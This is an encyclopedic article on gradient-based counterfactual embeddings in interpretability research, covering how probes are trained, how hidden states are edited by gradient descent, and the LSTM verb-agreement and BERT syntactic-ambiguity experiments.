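# Gradient-based counterfactual embeddings: editing a model's hidden states to test what it uses

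## Probes, hidden states and edits by gradient descent

Gradient-based counterfactual embeddings are internal states of a neural network that interpretability researchers edit to test whether the network uses a particular piece of information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researchers first train a probe, a small model that predicts this information from the network's internal state. They then use gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks, to change the state until the probe's prediction changes, and the network finishes its computation from the changed state. If it now writes the verb "lock" instead of "locks", that is some evidence that it was using the number of the subject. The name comes from *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021), a study of the language model BERT.

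### Why an accurate probe is not enough

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that one layer produces for one token is a hidden state, also called an embedding, an activation or a representation. Older recurrent networks process text one word at a time and produce a hidden state at each step.

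In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds to the hidden state and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part is a small network that transforms each token's state separately. Whatever one layer writes can therefore stay in the hidden state for all the later ones, whether or not any of them does anything with it. The same goes for a change that a researcher makes by hand.

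To train a probe, researchers collect hidden states from many inputs, label each with the property of interest, and fit a classifier while the model itself stays frozen. The simplest probe for a yes-or-no property is the logistic probe, $p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state $z$ and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. It is a linear probe because it applies $\sigma$ directly to that sum. Nonlinear probes add one or more layers of their own between $z$ and $\sigma$.

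High probe accuracy shows that the information can be read from the hidden states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the experiment shows nothing more, because the model has already learned its task and only supplies hidden states, and the probe's score is calculated without reference to that task.

A probe can recover a property that doesn't help with the task a network was trained on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, since it never varied. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks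 started with. When they started from random vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 61 and 64%, but it was again about the same with and without the restriction. The automatic rule for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the benchmark's own labels only 89% of the time, so the training data probably still varied somewhat in tense. Their artificial task avoids this problem. The networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the letter "c" appeared in half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance.

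Larger and newer models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They split the model's hidden states into 16,384 learned features and ranked these by how strongly the probe weights them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing sets of features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for sets that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random sets.

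A probe may not be detecting the property it is named for. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports a test in which the hidden states did not contain the concept at all. Probe accuracy was near 50% when the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, and it rose as the two became correlated, because the probe could use the main-task feature instead. Barez and colleagues conclude that probes are best for raising hypotheses, which an intervention then has to test. Probing that includes such an intervention is called causal probing.

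### The edit, step by step

Choose a layer $k$ and cut the model there. Call the layers up to $k$ the first part, $M_{k-}$, and the layers after it the second part, $M_{k+}$. For an input $x$, the first part produces the hidden state $z = M_{k-}(x)$ and the second part turns it into the output, $M_{k+}(z)$. Nothing has changed so far, and running the two parts in sequence gives exactly what the whole model gives. The edit goes in at the cut. With $f$ for the probe, $y$ for the value it should read afterwards and $L$ for the probe's loss (how far its reading is from $y$), the procedure is:

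1. Run $M_{k-}$ on the input, record $z$, and set $z' = z$.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_{z'} L(f(z'), y)$, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state.
3. Update $z' \leftarrow z' - \eta\, \nabla_{z'} L(f(z'), y)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies.
5. Run $M_{k+}$ on $z'$ and compare the result with $M_{k+}(z)$.

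Unlike ordinary training, which updates the weights on fixed data, this method updates the hidden state and keeps the weights of both the probe and the model fixed.

Gradient descent can stop when the loss falls below a threshold, after a set number of steps, or when the loss no longer improves. The choice matters because a logistic probe's loss keeps shrinking as the state moves in the right direction, so without a limit the edit would carry the state arbitrarily far. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by letting each number in the hidden state move no more than a fixed distance. The study also measures how thorough and how precise such edits are.

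A hidden state with two numbers can illustrate the method. Suppose a logistic probe has weights $w = (2, 0)$ and bias $b = 0$, the state starts at $z = (-1, 0.5)$, the target value is 1 and the step size is 0.5. The gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, with respect to $z$ is $(p-1)\,w$.

| Updates so far | State $z'$ | Probe's probability $p$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1.00, 0.50) | 0.12 | (−1.76, 0) |
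| 1 | (−0.12, 0.50) | 0.44 | (−1.12, 0) |
| 2 | (0.44, 0.50) | 0.71 | (−0.59, 0) |

Two updates change the probe's prediction but leave the second number unchanged, because the probe gives that number zero weight. If the later layers get the same property from the second number, the output will stay the same even though the model uses the property.

The formula also shows that a linear probe's gradient is always $w$ multiplied by a single number, $p - y$, so the hidden state affects only the length of each step. Under plain gradient descent, every edit toward a given value therefore moves the state in the same direction. In practice this is close to steering with a fixed vector, where researchers add the same vector to every hidden state to shift a model's behaviour. A probe for three or more values has several weight vectors, and the edit stays in the space they span. Optimisers such as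 Adam take a different path because they rescale each coordinate separately.

With a nonlinear probe, the direction of the edit depends on the current state. Suppose the probe computes $p = \sigma(z_1 z_2)$, the sigmoid of the product of the two numbers. Raising $p$ then means moving along $(z_2, z_1)$. The probe gives the states $(-1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ the same probability, but the direction is $(0.5, -1)$ from the first and $(-0.5, 1)$ from the second, which are exact opposites. A nonlinear probe can therefore track a property that the model stores differently in different contexts. However, its flexibility also means it can pick up patterns that the model doesn't use.

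Tucker and colleagues call $z'$ counterfactual because it represents what $z$ would have been if the features the probe uses had been different. Erasure, by contrast, removes the property without replacing it. In the two-number example, erasure along the probe's direction gives $(0, 0.5)$, where the probe outputs 0.5 and favors neither answer, whereas the gradient edit crosses to the other side of the probe's decision boundary.

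The term "counterfactual" somewhat overstates what the procedure does, though. If the sentence had been about several boys, the model would have produced a particular hidden state, probably different from the original in many respects. The loss requires only that the probe's prediction change, so $z'$ may not resemble that state.

### Reading the result

One of Canby and colleagues' examples is the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The model prefers "locks" to "lock", and an edit has just changed the probe's prediction of the subject's number from singular to plural.

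If the model switches to "lock", its later layers probably use at least some of what the probe reads. The switch is stronger evidence of this than any level of probe accuracy, because it is a change in the model's own output.

If the model still produces "locks" after the edit, it may not use the subject's number at this layer. But the probe may have been reading a different representation of the property from the one the model uses, or a second copy may have survived in the same hidden state or in that of another token. The edit may also have been too weak, or the code may not have worked. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after erasure does not show that the information is unused, and the same reasoning applies to gradient edits.

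A null result from editing hidden states can mean little without a check that the edit is able to change the model's output. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, as it reasoned in writing through several candidate answers. They moved its hidden states at layer 20 along the exact gradient of a probe that reads candidates, by 0.4 times the length of the state. As a check, they made this edit where the model writes its final answer, pushing toward a different candidate. The answer changed in none of 400 cases. At other positions the edit changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so it was reaching the model. But they had decided in advance that a failed check would make the experiment uninterpretable, and they drew no conclusion from it.

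They then replaced whole hidden states at layer 20. Just before the model was going to name one candidate, they inserted the state from just before it named another. The model then named that other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the inserted state came from a random position, so layer 20 clearly held something that controlled the next name. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because they acted at different places in the text, and a state from just before a word more or less has to contain what the later layers need to write it.

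The model may also respond in a way nobody predicted, for example by producing an unrelated verb or nonsense, or by treating "keys" as the subject. One explanation is that the edit changed properties other than its target. In most sentences the subject and the nearest noun agree in number, so a probe for one may partly detect the other, and the edit then changes both. Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that with gradient edits it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the target property or from these side effects.

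Another explanation comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier changes its answer even though what it classifies has not meaningfully changed. In the textbook case, a network mislabels a photograph after alterations too faint to see. One common way to make such a photograph is to follow the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels. A gradient edit is the same computation, with the hidden state in place of the photograph and the probe in place of the network, so Canby and colleagues can make their edits with three existing attack algorithms.

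The problem is worse with larger hidden states. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. If a linear probe's weights average 0.05 in absolute value, moving every number by just 0.01 in the direction that raises the probe's output shifts the weighted sum by about 2, enough to take that output from 0.27 to 0.73. The probe's output is now "plural", but the rest of the model may still process the sentence as singular, with the edit acting only as noise.

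Tucker and colleagues answer that their edits move an ambiguous sentence from one valid reading to another, whereas an attack on an image aims for a wrong label. They add that an edit that changed only the probe's output would also be informative, because it would suggest that the probe and the model rely on different things. Both points are fair, but aiming for a valid reading does not prevent the gradient from reaching it by a shortcut.

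The effect of a shortcut on the rest of the model depends on the natural distribution, the range of hidden states the model produces on real inputs. Suppose the second number in the two-number example is always minus half the first. The starting state $(-1, 0.5)$ fits this rule, and so would $(1, -0.5)$ on the other side. The edit ended at $(0.44, 0.50)$, which breaks the rule, so this state is off-distribution and training did not prepare the later layers for it.

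Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common ways of editing hidden states produce states outside the natural distribution. Some of these departures are harmless because the later layers ignore the direction in which the state has moved. They call others pernicious, as in a small network they built by hand. In this network, every real input of class A activates one of two units, and no real input activates a third. They edited states of class B by adding the average difference between the classes. One of the two edited states flipped to class A, but its entire score came from the third unit. When they moved that state back into the natural distribution, the flip disappeared.

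So even the hoped-for outcome can come about through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models that were inactive on all of their test prompts. They ran a method that uses gradient descent to learn which direction of the hidden state to swap between two inputs to change the output. On a task about "he" and "she", between 81 and 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways, in every version where the pathway could be detected from single units. Because the pathways were planted to be found, these results are weak evidence of how often this happens in unmodified models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on individual units leaving their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one restricted version of the search on verb agreement.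 Liu and Chen did not test probe-gradient edits. Such an edit optimises the probe's reading rather than the model's output, so there is less pressure towards a hidden pathway, but the edit can still activate one.

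## Correcting verb agreement in an LSTM

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used a probe's gradient to edit hidden states, three years before the method got its current name. They studied a recurrent language model that sometimes gave the wrong form of a verb a higher probability than the right one. They used probes to find the point in the sentence where the model's encoding of singular or plural went wrong. When they changed the hidden state at that point, the model gave the right form the higher probability more often.

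### The task and the network

Matching a verb to its subject gets harder when other nouns come between the two. In "The average of estimates of the 10 economists polled puts", the verb "puts" agrees with "average", although two plural nouns are closer to it. Linguists call such misleading nouns attractors.

The model and the test both come from *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018). The model reads a sentence up to the verb and is scored correct if it gives the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. The English test has 41 original sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the content words, so the model can't rely on meaning. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" becomes "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance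 and finds". When Giulianelli and colleagues ran the test, the model got 78.1% of the originals and 70.7% of the variants right.

The model is an LSTM (long short-term memory network) with two layers. At each word, a layer produces two vectors of 650 numbers: a hidden activation $h_t$, which it passes upward to the next layer or the output, and a memory cell $c_t$, which carries information along the sentence. The update is

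$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number and $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content computed from the current input and the previous hidden activation. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ contain values between 0 and 1. They control how much old memory stays, how much new content enters and how much of the memory reaches the hidden activation. If $f_t$ is close to 1 and $i_t$ close to 0, a value in the memory cell can last for many words almost unchanged. An LSTM can carry the number of the subject past an attractor in this way, and it can carry a researcher's edit in the same way.

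### Finding where the encoding fails

Giulianelli and colleagues call their probes diagnostic classifiers. The term comes from *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017). Hupkes and colleagues trained networks on nested sums such as (5 - (2 + 3)). A network could solve these by keeping a running total or by working out each bracket separately and storing the intermediate results. Each strategy requires the hidden state to hold different quantities after each symbol, so they trained probes to predict those quantities and found that the running total fitted the hidden states better.

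Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe for each component of each LSTM layer to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural. They used 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. Averaged over time steps, the probe on the second layer's memory cell was 91% accurate on sentences where the LSTM went on to prefer the right verb, and 65% accurate on sentences where it didn't.

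An average over the whole sentence does not show when the encoding fails, so they used a temporal generalization matrix, a tool neuroscientists use to study how brain signals change over time. They lined up sentences so that the subject was at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. They trained a separate probe on the memory cell at each step and tested every probe at every step. The diagonal shows how well each probe does at its own step, and the other cells show how well it does at other steps. A probe from any step works at all of them if the network encodes number the same way throughout, but only near the step where it was trained if the encoding changes.

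In sentences the LSTM got right, probes trained on steps 1 to 5 worked well on one another's steps, but probes trained on the subject and the verb worked poorly on other steps. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the LSTM encodes number in at least two ways, one around the time it reads the subject and a more stable one for the words between the subject and the verb.

In sentences the LSTM got wrong, accuracy on the diagonal was already lower at the first two steps, before any attractor appeared. At steps 4 and 5, after the attractor, it fell below chance. They take this to mean that no information about number was left. But a probe without that information would be right about half the time, so a score below chance suggests that it was detecting the attractor's number instead.

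Later work on the same LSTM supports that reading. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) excluded two units that turned out to be special and trained a probe on the remaining units at the subject. In sentences where the second noun had the opposite number, the probe's predictions were almost perfectly reversed by the time the LSTM had processed that noun.

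The researchers chose where to edit based on the early failure. If number was already poorly encoded at the subject, correcting it there might help the LSTM make the verb agree with the subject despite the attractor. They report no edits at other positions, so the experiment doesn't show that the subject was the best place to edit.

### The edit and its effect

Giulianelli and colleagues trained four new probes, one for the hidden activation and one for the memory cell in each of the two layers. They ran the LSTM up to and including the subject and computed each probe's error relative to the correct grammatical number. They then moved the activations against the gradient of that error, with a step size of 0.5, and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence. They describe a slight adjustment and don't mention repeating it until the probe's prediction changes.

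*Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) describes the 2018 study's probes as linear. If they were logistic, each edit was a multiple of the probe's weights $w$, and was larger when the probe gave the correct grammatical number a lower probability. The state moves by 0.05 times $w$ if that probability is 0.9, and by 0.4 times $w$, eight times as far, if it is 0.2.

| Test sentences | Without the edit | With the edit |
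|---|---|---|
| Original (41) | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense variants (369) | 70.7% | 75.6% |

To check that the edit had not disrupted the LSTM in other ways, they compared its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on a small set of sentences with and without the edit, and found no strong differences. Severe damage is therefore unlikely, but perplexity is averaged over many words unrelated to agreement, so a local problem could go unnoticed.

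Their printed example begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Before the edit, the LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher log probability (-5.70) than "suggests" (-5.75). After the edit, "suggests" rose to -5.69 and "suggest" fell to -6.44, while the scores for the words in between changed by less than 0.03. So the edit worked mostly by making the wrong verb less likely. If these are natural logarithms, "suggest" lost about half of its probability.

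Probes were more accurate at the subject, as expected, because the edit was designed to improve their predictions. They also remained more accurate at later steps, and in some components the gain grew. Probe accuracy improved even in the gates, which the researchers had not edited. The LSTM computes its gates from the previous hidden activation, so the edit had entered the model's ordinary processing and had not just remained unused in the memory cell.

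### What the repair does and doesn't establish

The percentages are based on few sentences. On the originals, the number correct rose from 32 to 35. On the 369 nonsense variants, it rose from 261 to 279, but these variants aren't independent because every group of nine has the same structure. Giulianelli and colleagues report only the net change, not how many sentences went from right to wrong. They chose the step size of 0.5 empirically but don't say on which data. If they used the test sentences, the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

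Some of the answers counted as errors may be acceptable. About half of the English test is designed around two verbs that share a subject, and Gulordava and colleagues found ambiguous cases among these, such as "if you have any questions or need/needs".

In her thesis, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, Hupkes (2020) argues that changing a model's behaviour through a probe clearly demonstrates that what the probe learned is causally involved in that behaviour. The result supports this for some sentences, but the edit was corrective, pushing the hidden state towards the number the subject really had. A counterfactual edit pushes towards a value the property does not have in that sentence. For example, one could take a singular subject that the LSTM handles correctly, push the hidden state towards plural, and check whether the LSTM now prefers the plural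 verb. This would only require changing the procedure's target label, and later agreement tests on BERT did push number to the opposite value.

A corrective edit reveals little in sentences where the LSTM already chooses the right verb. The probe is usually right in those sentences too, so the edit is small, and it can only leave the verb correct or make it wrong. The gain therefore comes entirely from sentences the LSTM originally got wrong. In some of these, the LSTM may have given nearly equal probability to two verb forms, such as "suggest" and "suggests", so a small edit could change its choice. A counterfactual edit would have to overcome a preference that the LSTM had formed correctly, and a general improvement in the LSTM's processing could not explain a switch to an ungrammatical verb.

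The researchers had to supply the correct grammatical number for every sentence, so the LSTM could not achieve the higher accuracy by itself on new text. Corrective edits are useful in practice when the correct value is available from another source, and researchers later used them to inject correct parses into a question-answering model.

The paper compares the edited LSTM only with the unedited one. It reports no edits in random directions and none guided by a probe for an unrelated property. A random-direction control would have been especially useful because the LSTM chooses between only two verbs, so any edit that reverses its preference in a sentence it got wrong counts as a repair. The edits were also largest where the probe was most wrong, which tended to be in the sentences the LSTM got wrong. Random edits of the same sizes could therefore have repaired more sentences than they broke.

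Newer experiments on larger models show that this worry is realistic. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes repairing wrong answers to maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B by transplanting hidden states. When random vectors of the same length replaced the transplanted states, 20.7% of the successful repairs still succeeded. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering a language model in a random direction lowered its rate of one type of story event by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. Steering along the probe's direction had a clear effect beyond that, between 18 and 34 points. The gains in the LSTM were 7.3 and 4.9 points. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but gains of this size need a control.

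A random direction is a fairly weak control, since the later computation may ignore it. A stronger control would be an edit of the same size guided by a probe for, say, tense, because that direction carries real information about the sentence. If this edit repaired far fewer verbs, the effect would be specific to number. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds another option, a probe trained on shuffled labels. This tests whether the link between hidden states and labels matters, or whether any direction produced by probe training would work as well.

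Experiments without gradient edits give better evidence that this LSTM uses grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and found two in the second layer with unusually large effects on agreement. In sentences like "the boys near the car greet", removing one unit cut accuracy from 92% to 48%. Removing the other cut it from 87.2% to 54.2% when the subject was singular and the noun between it and the verb was plural. In both units, the input gate opens at the subject and then largely closes, while the forget gate preserves the stored value until the verb. The 2018 edit may have worked by changing the values stored in such units.

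Edits towards singular and towards plural may not work equally well, though. Jumelet and colleagues broke down the same LSTM's predictions by source and found that its plural predictions depend strongly on the subject, while singular is closer to a default. An edit towards singular might therefore work partly by removing evidence for plural, which would fit the drop in "suggest". Giulianelli and colleagues don't report results for the two directions separately.

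Most of the errors also remained, even though the researchers had supplied the right answer. The LSTM originally got 108 nonsense variants wrong, and the intervention reduced that total by only 18. One reason may be that not every error begins at the subject. Hupkes compared the two number units in sentences the LSTM got right and sentences it got wrong. In simple constructed sentences, the units stored the correct number equally well in both groups, so the mistakes probably arose from conflicting information elsewhere in the network. In Wikipedia sentences, the units themselves behaved somewhat differently when the LSTM was wrong.

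## Switching between two readings of an ambiguous sentence in BERT

According to *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022), Giulianelli and colleagues made a single update of fixed size to the LSTM's hidden states. They always updated towards the correct value. When Tucker and colleagues applied the idea to BERT, they repeated the update until the probe's loss stopped falling, and they edited the same hidden states towards two different values. The property they edited was the grammatical structure of a whole sentence, and they chose sentences that allow two structures. If BERT uses structure to predict a missing word, the two edits should make it predict different words.

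### How a probe measures a parse tree

A parse tree shows how the words of a sentence fit together. A dependency tree links every word to the word it depends on, except the root, which is usually the main verb. In "The woman saw the boy", the root is "saw", both nouns link to it, and each "the" links to its noun. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

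| | The | woman | saw | the | boy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance from "boy" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distances between all pairs of words show which words are linked in the tree, because linked words are at distance 1. Depths give the direction of each link, since the deeper of two linked words depends on the other. Depths alone don't determine the tree, because both nouns here have depth 1, so depth doesn't show which "the" belongs to which noun.

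Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed two probes that look for these numbers in hidden states. With $h_i$ for the hidden state of word $i$, the probes predict

$$\text{distance}(i,j) = \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2, \qquad \text{depth}(i) = \|C h_i\|^2,$$

where $B$ and $C$ are matrices learned from sentences that people have parsed by hand. The matrices are there because a hidden state also carries much that has nothing to do with structure.

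Suppose one matrix were used for both depth and distance, and it sent "saw" to the point (0, 0), "woman" to (1, 0) and "boy" to (0, 1). The squared lengths are 0, 1 and 1, which are the right depths. The squared distance between "woman" and "boy" is 1 + 1 = 2, which is also right, whereas the unsquared distance would be about 1.41. Squaring works because each link can have its own perpendicular direction, so the squared length of a path equals the number of links in it. A blog post about the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, reports that squared distances performed considerably better in practice.

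Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and the earlier model ELMo, but not for simple baselines. Researchers still use the distance formula, for instance in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026).

These probes count as linear because they apply a single matrix, but the squaring makes their gradients depend on the hidden state, unlike a logistic probe's. For one pair of words, the gradient of the distance probe's loss with respect to $h_i$ is a multiple of $B^\top B(h_i - h_j)$, so an edit moves the two words closer together or farther apart under the probe's distance. The depth probe's gradient is a multiple of $C^\top C h_i$, so an edit lengthens or shortens each word's vector independently of the other words.

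Tucker and colleagues used both of these probes and added two deeper versions of the distance probe, which replace the single matrix with a network of two or three layers, with 1,024 units in each hidden layer. This went against a common recommendation to keep probes simple. Hewitt and Manning had done so because a probe that learns to parse sentences by itself would reveal little about BERT. Other researchers argued that a more flexible probe is always preferable because it recovers more of the information in the hidden states. An intervention gives some evidence on this question, because edits made with a probe that does its own parsing are less likely to change BERT's predictions in the right way.

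### One sentence with two trees

BERT learns by predicting missing words from the words on both sides of the gap. One test sentence is "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". With "was", it contains two statements: the woman saw the boy, and the dog was falling. With "were", it means the woman saw that the boy and the dog were both falling.

The two readings have different trees. The numbers below follow a common convention that places the first of two joined nouns above the second, and "falling" above "was" or "were". The trees in the experiment may differ in detail.

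| | Singular reading ("was") | Plural reading ("were") |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from "boy" to "dog" | 3 | 1 |
| Distance from "boy" to the gap | 3 | 2 |
| Distance from "dog" to the gap | 2 | 3 |
| Depth of "boy" | 1 | 2 |
| Depth of "dog" | 2 | 3 |
| Depth of the gap | 2 | 2 |

To test one layer, the researchers edit the hidden states of all its tokens, including the one at the gap, so that the distances measured by the probe move toward those in the plural tree. If the distances start close to those in the singular tree, the edit moves "boy" and "dog" closer together and moves the gap closer to "boy" and farther from "dog". If BERT's later layers use the structure that the probe detects, "were" should become more likely and "was" less likely. A second edit, from the original states toward the singular tree, should have the opposite effect.

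Both "was" and "were" are correct in this sentence, so a general improvement in the model's processing can't explain why one edit favours "were" and the other "was". Such an improvement could have helped to repair the LSTM's verbs.

The researchers wanted to learn how a model uses structure, as well as whether it does, so they chose a method that changes the property to another value. They contrast this with amnesic probing, which suppresses the features a probe relies on.

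### The procedure and the test sentences

Tucker and colleagues used two versions of BERT. One was a large model trained to fill in missing words, and the other was trained further on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short texts. In each model, they trained all four probes on each of 25 layers, counting the input embeddings as a layer. They used 5,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text.

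They made the edits with the Adam optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and a patience of 5,000, so each edit continued until the probe's loss had not improved for 5,000 updates in a row. In brief trials, patience values from 50 upwards gave similar results. A single edit took less than a minute on a desktop graphics card, and edits run in batches of 80 took less than a second each on average.

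Unlike Canby and colleagues' edits, these edits have no limit on how far a hidden state can move. Adam typically changes each number in the state by at most about the learning rate per update, so 10,000 updates could change a number by about 1.

The four test sets each contain a different kind of ambiguity.

| Test set | Sentences | Example | The two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 243 | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling | The gap takes "was" or "were" |
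| NP/Z | 60 | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran | The gap takes an adverb ("immediately") or a noun ("she") |
| Relative clause | 192 | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge | The women and the men were desperate, or only the men |
| Prepositional phrase | 144 | The girl saw the boy with the telescope | The girl or the boy had the telescope |

The first two sets are for the gap-filling model. In an NP/Z sentence, the first verb has either a noun phrase or nothing (zero) as its object. With "immediately" in the gap, the vet ran and "scratched" has no object. With "she", the dog scratched the vet. Of these 60 sentences, 24 came from a study of human reading and the researchers generated the other 36 from a template. Both groups gave similar results.

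The other two sets are for the question-answering model, which reads a sentence with a question such as "Who was desperate?" and selects a stretch of the sentence as its answer. An answer that begins at "The smart women" fits one reading, and an answer that begins at "rich men" fits the other.

For the gap-filling model, they compared only a short list of candidate words and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. The coordination list was "was", "is", "were", "are" and "as". A follow-up study, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), grouped "as" with the plural verbs. This makes sense if the woman saw the boy and the dog "as falling", because both nouns are then objects of "saw". The NP/Z list had 18 words, chosen from the model's most likely predictions both before and after the edits.

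The study compared conditions using a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test with a threshold of p < 0.01. This test ranks the per-sentence differences between two conditions by size and checks whether those in the predicted direction outweigh the others. It assumes that the sentences are independent, which is doubtful here because the 243 coordination sentences are all the combinations of 15 content words in one template, including oddities such as "The child heard the building and the truck ___ orange". The test can show that the edits work reliably on this template, but not how well they would work on other sentences.

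### Results in the gap-filling model

The three-layer distance probe shifted the model's predictions in the expected direction on both test sets.

| Comparison | Coordination: plural words | NP/Z: adverbs |
|---|---|---|
| More likely after the matching edit than with no edit | Layers 6 to 14, and some others | Layers 4 to 13 |
| More likely after the matching edit than after the opposite edit | Layers 4 to 21 | Layers 5 to 19 |

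Comparing the two edits with each other gives better evidence than comparing either one with the unedited model. An edit could raise the share of plural words simply by disturbing the hidden states, but that effect should be about the same whichever tree was the target.

The researchers don't explain why the effect is limited to these layers. In the earliest layers, BERT may not yet represent much of the sentence's structure. In the last few, it may already have used the structure to predict a word, so editing it would have little effect. The effect appears in many consecutive layers, but these results aren't independent, because each layer passes most of its hidden state on to the next.

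They examined one NP/Z sentence more closely, "as the author wrote the book ___ grew". Without an edit, the model predicted "it" or "they". Editing layer 5 with the adverb tree made words such as "suddenly" more likely, and editing it with the noun tree made nouns more likely. The two trees differ only in whether "book" attaches to "grew", as in the adverb tree, or to "wrote", as in the noun tree.

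Edits with the depth probe produced no consistent shift on either test set. Deeper versions of the probe did no better, so the probe's simplicity was not the reason. Tucker and colleagues conclude that the model seems to use a representation of structure based on distances between words.

Differences between the two trees may also help explain why distance edits worked better. In the sentence about the author, the readings differ by one link. Moving it changes 12 of the 28 distances between the eight words (counting the gap), each by one, but changes the depths of only "book" and the "the" before it. The gap has the same depth under both readings, as it does in the sentence about the falling dog, so a depth edit provides no basis for treating the gap's own hidden state differently under the two readings. A distance edit, however, moves the gap relative to the nouns. Since BERT predicts the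 missing word at the gap, this could make distance edits more effective even if the model used both kinds of information. The researchers didn't test this explanation. In a 2022 study, they reproduced the contrast in a smaller BERT model, but also got clear effects with depth probes after changing how they trained the probes.

The negative result with depth serves as a control. The depth and distance probes learned from the same sentences, and their edits used the same optimiser, but only the distance edits had the predicted effect. So not every edit made with a syntactic probe produces these shifts.

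Deeper distance probes predicted tree distances more accurately than the linear one, and edits made with them had stronger effects on the model. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the usual advice to prefer simple probes may therefore be misleading. If the deeper probes had mostly been doing their own parsing, their edits would not obviously have had stronger effects on BERT's predictions. However, Tucker and colleagues don't report how far each probe's edits moved the hidden states. The stronger effects could mean that the deeper probes found a representation closer to the one BERT uses, or just that their edits were larger. Comparing edits of equal size would help separate these explanations.

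### Results in the question-answering model

None of the probes produced consistent effects in the question-answering model. On both test sets, the choice of layer to edit mattered more than the choice of target tree. The probes themselves were accurate, and trees reconstructed from the edited states had the intended structure.

Tucker and colleagues take this as a sign, though not proof, that the model may not use the structure the probes detect. They note that it fits earlier evidence that training a language model for a specific task makes its representations less similar to human ones. Their success with the gap-filling model shows that the procedure can work in a network of this kind, which makes a simple coding error less likely. But that success doesn't show that the probes had found the right features in this model, and the 2022 study reversed the result with differently trained probes.

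The relative-clause sentences may also have been a hard test. The unedited model assigned a probability of about 0.9 to starting its answer in the first noun phrase, "The smart women". Edits towards the reading that includes the women could raise this only slightly, so most of the evidence had to come from edits towards the other reading, which had to overcome the high initial probability.

### Related tests in other language models

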